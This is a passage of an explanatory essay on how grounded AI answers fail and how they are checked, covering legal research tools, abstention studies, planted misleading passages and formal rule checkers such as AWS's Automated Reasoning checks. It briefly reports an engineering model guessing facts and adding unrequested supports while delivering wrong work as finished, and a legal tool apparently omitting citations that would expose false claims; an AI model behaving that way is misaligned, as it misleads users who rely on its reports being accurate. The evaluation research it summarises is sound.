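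Even when the search finds the right document, the model may use a passage without the exception or ruling that limits it. Lexis+ AI told a user that unauthorised sleeping or camping on state-owned land was a misdemeanour in Missouri, citing *Byrd v. State*, the case in which Missouri's Supreme Court struck that law down. The opinion describes the law before rejecting it, and a passage from that description looks like a statement of current law. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents the tool had retrieved but not which passages, so they could not tell whether the model had received the ruling.

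One remedy is to attach to each passage the text it depends on. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes STARA, a statute-research tool built at Stanford that adds definitions, cross-references and parent provisions to each section of a statute before a model reads it. This would have helped the library manager in the earlier example, provided the section on thermostat heights refers to the safe-harbor rule.

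### Outdated, inapplicable and unreliable sources

Ask Practical Law AI treated the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. Lexis+ AI made the same mistake by citing a case that no court had overturned and relying on its description of an older case that the Supreme Court had overturned. A lawyer who checked only whether the cited case was still valid would have missed the error.

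Westlaw marks overruled cases with a red flag. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's AI tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the sentence first and then left out the citation because the case was flagged. If so, a feature meant to protect users made it harder for them to check the claims most likely to be false.

Statute books also contain rules that no longer apply. When asked how Michigan calculates unemployment benefits, STARA quoted a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, which remains in the code as a historical record. The answer included the date, so a careful reader could have noticed that the formula was out of date.

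A rule can also be current and official but not cover the person who asked. Pinecone, which sells search technology for RAG systems, gives an invented example in *True, Relevant, and Wrong*. A customer asks about replacing a broken toaster, and the chatbot cites a 24-month warranty. The company then rejects the claim because a different policy applies to that customer, such as one that lasts 12 months and requires registration. If only the company's customer records show which policy applies, searching the policy documents can't settle the question, and the chatbot has to check those records or ask the customer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly proposes that a real citation in a legal answer should count only if the authority fits the jurisdiction, date, court and claim.

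Legal databases contain mostly authoritative documents, but a chatbot that searches the open web may rely on sources with no authority. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a study in which researchers tested six chatbots from five cities with questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments and 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

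| Chatbot | Share of links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

About one in six of the for-profit links led to clinics that offer a behavioural therapy for autism rather than stem cells. The researchers believe these clinics had written pages about stem cells only to attract search traffic. The study counted links and did not measure how many answers were wrong, and a clinic's page can support a true statement. But many of the businesses made unsupported claims about the conditions in question, and a reader sees the same small link whether it leads to a clinic or a health ministry. The range from 0.8% to 53% suggests that developers have considerable control over which sources their chatbots use.

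### When the source covers only part of the question

A good source may not contain everything the person asked about. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the supplied text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer need not be true, so a program can apply the test without knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the test correctly to 93% of 115 difficult examples.

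Models abstained less often when they were supplied with documents. The abstention rate fell from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose overall, so many of the additional answers were right, but when the text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

A developer could make the system abstain whenever the text is insufficient, but this would lose some correct answers. Leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, mostly because they already knew the answer, and sometimes by guessing between two options. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency test and the model's confidence to decide when to abstain. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share answered correctly by 2% to 10%.

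They counted text that covered only part of a question as insufficient. Mohammadi (2026) scored each part separately in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. He wrote five scenarios about immigration to the UK, studying abroad and software tools, each with a three-part question. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English test score is needed, and whether a 70% average is enough.

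Each scenario came with six versions of the reference material. Three covered one part of the question, two covered two parts, and one covered all three. Mohammadi designed the partial versions to tempt the model into a conclusion they did not support. One version includes the rules that a migrant must pay the UK's health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement to public healthcare as the main visa holder, but omits what the payment covers. A reader might easily conclude that paying the surcharge makes healthcare free for the whole family.

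Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each of the 30 cases five times. In the default condition, Mohammadi told the models only that they were advisory assistants and that the reference material followed. The other condition added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of the question. Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers.

| Share of parts | Haiku 4.5, default | Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama 3.1, default | Llama 3.1, instructed |
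|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not covered, but the model made a claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered, but the answer added an unsupported claim | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered, but the model did not answer | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

Without the instruction, both models usually filled the gaps from their own knowledge. With it, Haiku stopped doing this and Llama almost stopped, but Llama also began to withhold some answers that were in the material. Mohammadi counted unsupported claims even when they were true and did not check them against the actual rules, so the 71% and 90% are not error rates. Some of the additions may have been useful, but the student could not have told which sentences came from the university's material.

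### Following a source that is wrong

Instructing a model to abstain seems to work less well when the supplied text contains a wrong answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and two other small models on factual questions, with five passages for each. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, he changed a correct passage to support a wrong answer and mixed it with four irrelevant ones. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", he replaced Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's and left the rest of the passage the same.

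Models were told to abstain if the text was insufficient. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing from the text, but 41.6% when the text was misleading, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason step by step about whether the text was sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%.

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, even though all the prompts told the models to answer using only the supplied text. A model that names Anne Archer has followed that instruction, so its answer is grounded but false. The models also had little chance of noticing the error, since they answered only 12% of these questions correctly when given no passages.

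Setiawan then had the system compare each answer with one the model gave from memory, and abstain if the two conflicted. The share of misleading questions answered fell to 13.3%. But when the text was reliable, the system withheld half of the answers the model would otherwise have got right. A less strict version, which used a second program to check whether the passages contradicted the remembered answer, withheld 31%. A larger model knows more and might do better on famous singers. But a developer supplies a document of a town's parking rules because the model's memory of them is unreliable, so memory is a poor check on whether the document is right.

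### Answers firmer than their source

Most of the errors that remained in Mohammadi's test after the instruction were cases of strengthening, which means restating a claim in firmer terms than those in the source.

| Reference material | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| "most programmes require 6.5" | "the score needed is 6.5" |
| "a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract" | "you need explicit consent" |
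| "many job sites prohibit bots" | "No" |

Each answer is close enough to the source to pass a quick comparison, but a student with a score of 6.5 might apply to a programme that requires 7, and another with 6.0 might give up on a programme that would have accepted them. The second example is more cautious than the source, so following it may only lead to some unnecessary effort.

The measured rate of unsupported additions depends on the judge. When Mohammadi replaced Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, the share of covered parts with an unsupported addition rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku's instructed answers (from about 5 to more than 40 of 250 parts) and from 8% to 19% for Llama's. The gap-filling rates for instructed answers changed much less, rising from 0% to 2% for Haiku and from 6% to 9% for Llama.

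The new judge also removed the difference between the two models. In the default condition, the Haiku judge rated 54% of all parts as handled correctly by Haiku and 44% by Llama. With the Sonnet judge, the figures were 30% and 32%. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, but it was also more lenient than Sonnet towards Llama's, and Mohammadi thinks general leniency explains most of the change.

Neither judge is clearly right. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts, and his labels matched Haiku's on 20 and Sonnet's on 22. He then reread the parts where he and Haiku disagreed, and found strengthened answers that Haiku had missed, but also close paraphrases that he had wrongly flagged. By Sonnet's verdicts, Haiku handled 90% of all parts correctly when instructed. If faults were independent, about 27% of its three-part answers would still contain at least one fault.

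The pilot is small and uses small models. One person wrote all the cases, the rubric and the human labels, and both judges come from the same company. Haiku's instructed answers are so close to perfect on gap-filling that the test could not show whether a leading model does better. The pilot's most useful finding may be that strengthening is hard to measure, because people and judges disagree about when a paraphrase becomes a strengthening.

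### Citations that do not support the claim

A link to a source can make an unsupported claim look checked. One answer from Westlaw's tool included the false claim that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in Second Life, an online virtual world. In the cited passage, the court was only describing what the defendant, Second Life's operator, had announced. Several other answers gave the opposite of the cited court's decision. Magesh and colleagues found that reasoning errors like these contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, often when the search results seemed relevant.

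In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis replied that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection. The links did lead to real documents, so they protect a lawyer from citing an invented case, but not from citing a real case for a claim it does not support.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. The tracker includes errors from ordinary chatbots and omits errors that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate for research tools.

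Demir also tested whether models can tell when none of the available authorities fits. Each item is an excerpt from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model has to choose the right description from five. Every item had a "none of these" option, and in 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right description with a similar description of another case. Six inexpensive language models chose a wrong description in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model) of the altered items.

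Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, was wrong in only 30% of the altered items. But it also rejected the right description in 26% of the items that had one, while the language models did so in fewer than 8%. Demir kept the language models' reasoning to a minimum, so these rates may overstate the problem for models that reason longer. They still show that a model offered a way to abstain may not use it when a wrong source resembles the right one.

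### How far newer tools and models have improved

Later tests of legal tools give mixed results. Afane and colleagues asked the fifty-state survey features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law. Westlaw answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw answered "yes" too often. For example, it treated laws on deducting child support from unemployment benefits as permission to deduct food-stamp debts. Lexis+ AI answered "no" too often and found only 29% of the provisions in the reference answers. On a sample of 24 questions, half of its answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of fifty.

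STARA scored 83% against reference answers from lawyers at the US Department of Labor. When the researchers checked STARA's apparent errors, they found 135 provisions that the lawyers had missed, and correcting for these raised its score to 92%. They did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison. The researchers belong to the group that developed STARA. They also had to cut most of the context from their Westlaw questions because Westlaw limits each question to 300 characters.

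The commercial tools in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) did much better, on questions that law firms considered typical of their work. Three specialist products and ChatGPT answered 78% to 81% of 200 questions accurately and outscored lawyers working without AI. Average scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, as Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports. The published scores may therefore overstate how well the industry's tools perform. In some answers, ChatGPT said it could not find a particular judgment or law but filled the gap from its own knowledge, and the graders sometimes gave it partial credit.

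Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, separate the effect of a better model from that of a better search, which none of the earlier tests does. They varied the two independently, on questions about the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) and a national civil code.

| Answers with at least one unsupported claim | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
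| GPT-5, keyword search | 20% | 8% |
| GPT-5, vector search | 36% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, keyword search | 30% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vector search | 48% | 32% |

GPT-5 did better than Llama with both keyword and vector search. On the GDPR, however, switching GPT-5 from keyword to vector search raised its error rate by 16 points, more than the gap between the two models with either search. With keyword search, only about 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR lacked support, but its answers contained 18 claims on average. If errors were independent, about 24% of answers of that length would contain at least one unsupported claim, close to the 20% observed. The 8% for the civil code may be too low, because a stricter count, which includes only answers that contradict the evidence, should give a smaller figure but gives 17%.

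The fourth premise of the argument for grounding is that the model will answer only from the document. When the document lacks the answer, this is now close to true, even for small models, if the developer gives a clear instruction. The same instruction works less reliably against strengthening, where the model states a claim more strongly than the document does. It reduces strengthening but does not eliminate it, and none of these studies measured strengthening in the leading models of late 2026. Better models also seem to misread their sources less often, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the legal tests used different questions.

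Neither remedy helps much when the source is outdated, unofficial or meant for someone else. A model that keeps strictly to its document will repeat last year's appeal deadline if it is given the town's old page. Whoever maintains the collection has to prevent this by removing expired versions, recording which cases each document covers and deciding which publishers to trust.

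## Checking answers against rules written for machines

A well-kept collection gives the model the right document, but someone still has to compare the answer with it. Most grounded systems show a link or a quoted passage and leave the comparison to the reader. Liao and Sundar's experiment suggests that many readers won't check the source, and those who do may miss an exception two pages later.

A program can make the comparison instead if someone first formalizes the rule, which means translating it from ordinary language into logic or code. Then, for each answer, a language model extracts the facts of the case and the answer's claim, a program checks whether the claim follows from the rule and those facts, and the system reports the result.

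### One rule in words and in logic

Suppose a town's swimming pool has the rule "Entry is free for anyone under 18. Full-time students also enter free until they turn 21." In logic this becomes

free entry ↔ (age < 18) ∨ (full-time student ∧ age < 21)

where ↔ means "exactly when", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".

A 19-year-old who takes one evening class asks a chatbot whether she has to pay. It replies, "No, students get in free until they turn 21." This is so close to the rule that she might believe it even after reading the rule. But she is too old for the formal rule's first condition, and her part-time course does not meet the second. The program therefore returns "not free", and the reply fails the check.

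| Facts extracted | Result for the claim "free entry" |
|---|---|
| Age 19, not a full-time student | Contradicts the rule |
| Age 19, full-time student | Follows from the rule |
| Age 19, type of course unknown | Could be true or false |
| Age 19, evening class wrongly recorded as full-time study | Follows from the rule, although the answer is wrong |

When the type of course is unknown, the program can identify it as the missing fact, so the chatbot can ask about it. Even with faultless logic, however, the program would accept the wrong answer if a fact were recorded wrongly or the formal rule contained a mistake, such as "student" where the town wrote "full-time student".

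### Tax law with and without a solver

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this division of labour makes answers more accurate. Twelve models answered questions from SARA, a public dataset on tax law. In one condition, a model received the statutes and the case and answered directly. In the other, it only translated the case into Prolog, a programming language for logic. A Prolog solver then worked out the answer by applying the statutes, which people had already coded.

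The solver helped most with arithmetic. On questions about how much tax someone owed, where only the exact amount counted, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10% to 82%. GPT-5.1, which was the most accurate at answering directly, gained only one point, from 82% to 83%.

SARA dates from 2020, so the models may have seen its cases in training. To estimate this, the researchers showed each model an original case among altered versions and asked it to pick the original. They put the original in positions the model tended not to choose, so that a habit of picking, say, the first option could not raise its score. After correction for chance, their more cautious estimates ranged from 25% for GPT-4o to 91% for Gemini 3 Pro.

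The researchers then wrote new versions of the questions. They changed the numbers in the statutes and the cases, and reworded the cases that needed no arithmetic. The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 models.

| Type of question | Direct, original | Direct, altered | Solver, original | Solver, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax owed | 58% | 50% | 83% | 80% |
| True or false, with arithmetic | 93% | 78% | 94% | 92% |
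| True or false, conceptual | 89% | 88% | 79% | 79% |

When the true-or-false questions with arithmetic were altered, accuracy fell by 15 points for direct answers and two points with the solver. GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly, but was 95% on both versions with the solver. Memorization would explain this pattern, and the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which seemed to have memorized the least, did not fall. But the altered questions may also have been harder, because their false statements gave amounts within 5% of the right one.

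Models scored about ten points higher on conceptual questions, such as whether one person counts as another's dependent, when they answered directly. With the solver, all 12 models scored between 76% and 81% on the original versions. Such similar scores suggest a shared obstacle, perhaps that the facts of these cases are hard to express in the coded statute's terms.

The solver also had an advantage on the questions with altered numbers, because the researchers calculated the correct answers by running the hand-coded statutes. Any mistake in that code would also have gone into the answer key. The study is good evidence that models can translate a case into the terms of an already formalized rule, but it does not test whether the formal rule matches the law.

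### Passing every rule with the wrong problem

The risk is greater when a model writes the formal version itself. *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release* (Yang and Wang, 2026) studies this in engineering. Topology optimization works out where to put a given amount of material in a part to make it as stiff as possible. The software needs a formal description of the problem, including where the part is held, where the loads act and which regions must stay solid or empty. Yang and Wang call this description a specification, but unlike a building standard, it has no authority of its own because it is only a translation of what an engineer asked for.

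OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol translated 50 written briefs. Forty contained everything it needed, seven left out a fact that it had to ask for, and three described impossible problems that it should refuse. In some conditions, the model had what Yang and Wang call grounding tools, which let it build the description piece by piece, view pictures of it and read the results of 13 automatic rules.

| Condition | Right outcomes out of 50 | Wrong descriptions delivered as finished | Questions asked |
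|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 37 | 1 | None allowed |
| Grounding tools | 44 | 6 | None allowed |
| Tools and questions | 50 | 0 | 59 |
| Tools and questions about marked assumptions only | 47 | 3 | 6 |

The model got more outcomes right with the tools, but its remaining failures were harder to see. With text alone, 12 of the 13 failures were visible because the model refused or produced something the software could not use, but all six failures with the tools looked like finished work.

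All six also passed every rule. The rules check, for example, that the supports hold the part still and that each load acts on something. A well-formed description of the wrong problem also meets these conditions. In five cases the model had guessed a missing fact, as its instructions required, and in the sixth it had added supports that nobody had requested. One of the errors would have made the part 164% more flexible under the intended load.

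Yang and Wang then planted faults in correct descriptions. The rules caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they were written to detect, but only 21 of 226 that changed what the engineer had asked for. Checking the finished calculation did not solve this problem. When they switched the rules off, the software certified a part whose load acted on a region that was supposed to be empty.

Letting the model ask questions removed the errors, but the conditions were ideal. A program with access to the correct description answered every question, whereas a real engineer may be unsure or inconsistent. The model also asked 45 of its 59 questions about briefs that already contained everything it needed. Limiting it to questions about values it had marked as assumptions cut the number to six, but three wrong descriptions got through.

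Claude Opus 5.5 had the same tools and permission to ask questions, but it asked only seven and delivered four wrong descriptions. Two of these mixed up units, an error that asking about a missing fact would not have prevented.

The counts are less certain than they look, because Yang and Wang wrote the briefs and judged the disputed results themselves. When one of them repeated the judgments without seeing the other's, they agreed on 33 of 41. Just telling the text-only model when its output had an invalid format raised its score from 37 to 42, so most of the improvement may have come from such feedback.

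### Rules that reject valid answers

A formal rule can also be too narrow. Developers increasingly ask language models to write the tests, answer keys and marking guides used to check whether other systems are correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this.

In one experiment, a model received 15 words and a simple condition, such as containing a double letter. It either judged each word separately or listed all the words that met the condition. The scores for both tasks combined precision and recall, as CitizenQuery's do. The open model Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing.

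Tests for computer code are a more realistic example. Models wrote tests from a description of what a function should do, and the researchers ran them on solutions they already knew to be right or wrong. Tests written by four Qwen2.5 models rejected at least 94% of the wrong solutions, but accepted only 19% to 42% of the right ones. Many tests checked for the wrong result or added requirements that were not in the description.

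Missing entries are particularly hard for a reviewer to find. Chen and colleagues took lists of synonyms, added two wrong words to some and removed two right words from others, and asked models to correct them. Qwen2.5 14B caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The 72B version restored 38% but also proposed more than five unsupported additions to each complete list.

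A missing entry is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong one, because it isn't on the page. If the pool's formal rule left out the exception for students, it would contain only the age limit of 18, which the town did set. Someone who read it without the original might find nothing wrong.

Models do much better when they can restate a condition instead of listing everything that meets it. Three Qwen2.5 models scored between 0.98 and 1.00 when asked to write the condition about the words as a short program. Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.1's score for listing words from 0.67 to 0.98. These results are encouraging for specifications, which often state their conditions outright. However, when models had to work out the expected results from a description of code, reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 0.65 to 0.86 but did not help GPT-5.1.

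One safeguard is to run each set of tests on a solution known to be right and discard the set if it rejects that solution. This cut wrongful rejections from at least 58% to about 5% or less, although only 5% to 39% of the sets were kept. The town could likewise run the pool's formal rule on cases it has already decided, including one of a 19-year-old full-time student.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

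Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a checker of this kind to companies that run chatbots. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document, and language models extract its rules and the variables those rules depend on. The customer reviews these using a report that links each rule to sentences in the document. The customer then tests the rules on sample questions and saves an unchangeable version for use.

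AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a full-time employee with 18 months' service who asks about parental leave. The formal rule is

(full-time ∧ months of service > 12) → eligible for parental leave

where → means "if … then". The chatbot replies that the employee is eligible. Several language models separately translate the question and reply into logic, and a solver compares the result with the rule. The main results are:

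| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and the stated facts |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts them |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false, depending on something not stated |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The stated facts conflict with the rules or with each other |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The models disagree too much about what the text means |

The reply about parental leave is VALID. The product only reports these results, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to show the reply, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

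This short rule may be weaker than a reader would expect, because it states who is eligible but not who is ineligible. If the chatbot told an employee with six months' service that they could take leave, and the policy had no other rule on eligibility, the result would be SATISFIABLE, not INVALID. The pool's rule avoids this problem because ↔ covers both directions.

A solver is especially useful when several rules interact. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes a visitor over 65 who has $35.40 and wants to enter a park in the low season. Admission is $37.50, less 40% for seniors, plus a $10 fee and 10% tax, for a total of $35.75. A chatbot answers that the visitor has too little money, which looks right, and two Claude models from 2025 accepted that answer.

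But the park sells $1 credits for 60 cents each. Using them reduces the discount to 25%, but with 15 credits the total comes to $35.34. The solver found this combination and reported SATISFIABLE, because whether the visitor can enter depends on buying credits.

AWS's claims for the product need more caution. In a June 2026 announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), the company advertises "up to 99% accuracy". This seems to correspond to what An and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for AWS, call soundness:

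soundness = 1 − (invalid answers approved ÷ all decisions)

A checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. In An and colleagues' own test, the product reached 99.4%, but it approved only 169 of 1,131 valid answers. Its accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42%.

| Checker | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Invalid answers approved (of 558) | Soundness | Accuracy |
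|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42% |
| AWS, a single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an LLM judge, with reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67% |

The AWS checker's approvals were correct 94% of the time, compared with 93% for the LLM judge, but the judge approved nearly four times as many valid answers. The AWS checker made far fewer wrong approvals in total, so it may suit a bank whose staff can handle the answers it doesn't approve. A public chatbot that withheld 85% of its valid answers would be of little use. These figures come from the product's developers, and there seems to be no independent test.

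AWS's documentation is more careful than its advertising. It warns that the translation step may contain errors and that a VALID result covers only what the customer's variables capture. In its example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The claim might pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

### Whether a rule needs reviewing only once

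A solver can guarantee only that an answer conforms to the formal rule, given the extracted facts. It cannot guarantee that the rule matches the document or that the facts match the person's situation. Mathematics has the same problem. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that a proof checker tests a proof against a formal statement but does not test whether that statement means the same thing as the original theorem.

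Ordinary language makes such mismatches likely. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model may silently choose one reading of an ambiguous requirement. In one of its examples, a medical pump must sound an alarm if a bolus (a single large dose) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. "Infused volume" could mean the volume of that dose or of everything the patient has received, and a program would apply either reading without error.

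Supporters of formalization can reply that an expert has to review the rule only once, and the system can then reuse it for every answer. If 10,000 people a year ask about free entry to the pool, checking each reply for one minute would take about 167 hours, while an expert could review the formal rule in a few minutes. Correcting a mistake in the rule would also correct every later check. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) uses this approach to review confidentiality agreements. Its system turns a company's negotiating policy into reusable logical rules, and for each contract a language model only answers small factual questions about the text.

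An earlier tax study by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, whose results Kordjamshidi and colleagues reprint, supports the reply. When GPT-5 translated both the statute and the case, it got the tax right 53% of the time and wrong 13%, and the system abstained on the rest. When people coded the statute instead, right answers fell to 50% and wrong ones to 2%. Across the five models in the study, the rate of wrong answers fell from 10–43% to 1–7%.

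But a single review helps only if the reviewer can find the mistakes. An and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when many complex rules interact, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that missing exceptions are the mistakes reviewers are most likely to overlook. Any error the reviewer misses will affect every later answer.

Readable summaries can help people check formal rules. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) asked people to review changes to rules about who may use a company's data and systems. On the hardest task, the reviewers' accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when they had a summary of what the rules allowed.

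Programs can also check some translations of sentences into logic. *FOL-Proof* (2026) works out the possible readings of a sentence by a fixed procedure and certifies a formula only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. When it can neither certify nor reject a formula, it abstains. If a sentence has two readings, *FOL-Proof* would certify a formula for either one, so someone who knows what the authority meant still has to choose between them.

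*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for exploring legal and everyday disputes. The tool uses a language model only to translate and explain. When a user types a new rule in plain English, the model proposes a formal version, and the tool displays it both in logic and as an "if … then" sentence generated from a template. The rule takes effect only if the user accepts it. A separate program with no language model then decides which conclusions to accept, reject or leave undecided.

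One of the tool's built-in cases is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court dispute over who owned a baseball. A user can switch off an assumption, such as the reliability of a witness, and see which conclusions change. When the model answers questions about the case, the tool checks the model's quotations word for word against the documents. The tool's safety still depends on how carefully people read the proposed rules. Bowers and colleagues describe the design but do not test how often users accept a wrong translation.

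Reviewing the rule once doesn't verify the facts, which differ for each person. The person asking is often best able to check them. If the pool's chatbot displayed "age 19, full-time student" beside its answer, the woman who takes an evening class could correct the error without understanding any logic.

The fifth premise, that someone can check the answer against the document, therefore holds best for exact provisions such as age limits, deadlines and amounts, once an expert has approved the formal rule and the person has confirmed the facts. It is weaker for long sets of rules with many exceptions, where the expert's review may fail. It does not hold for provisions that call for judgment, such as "to the maximum extent feasible", because a program can apply only its author's definition of "feasible".
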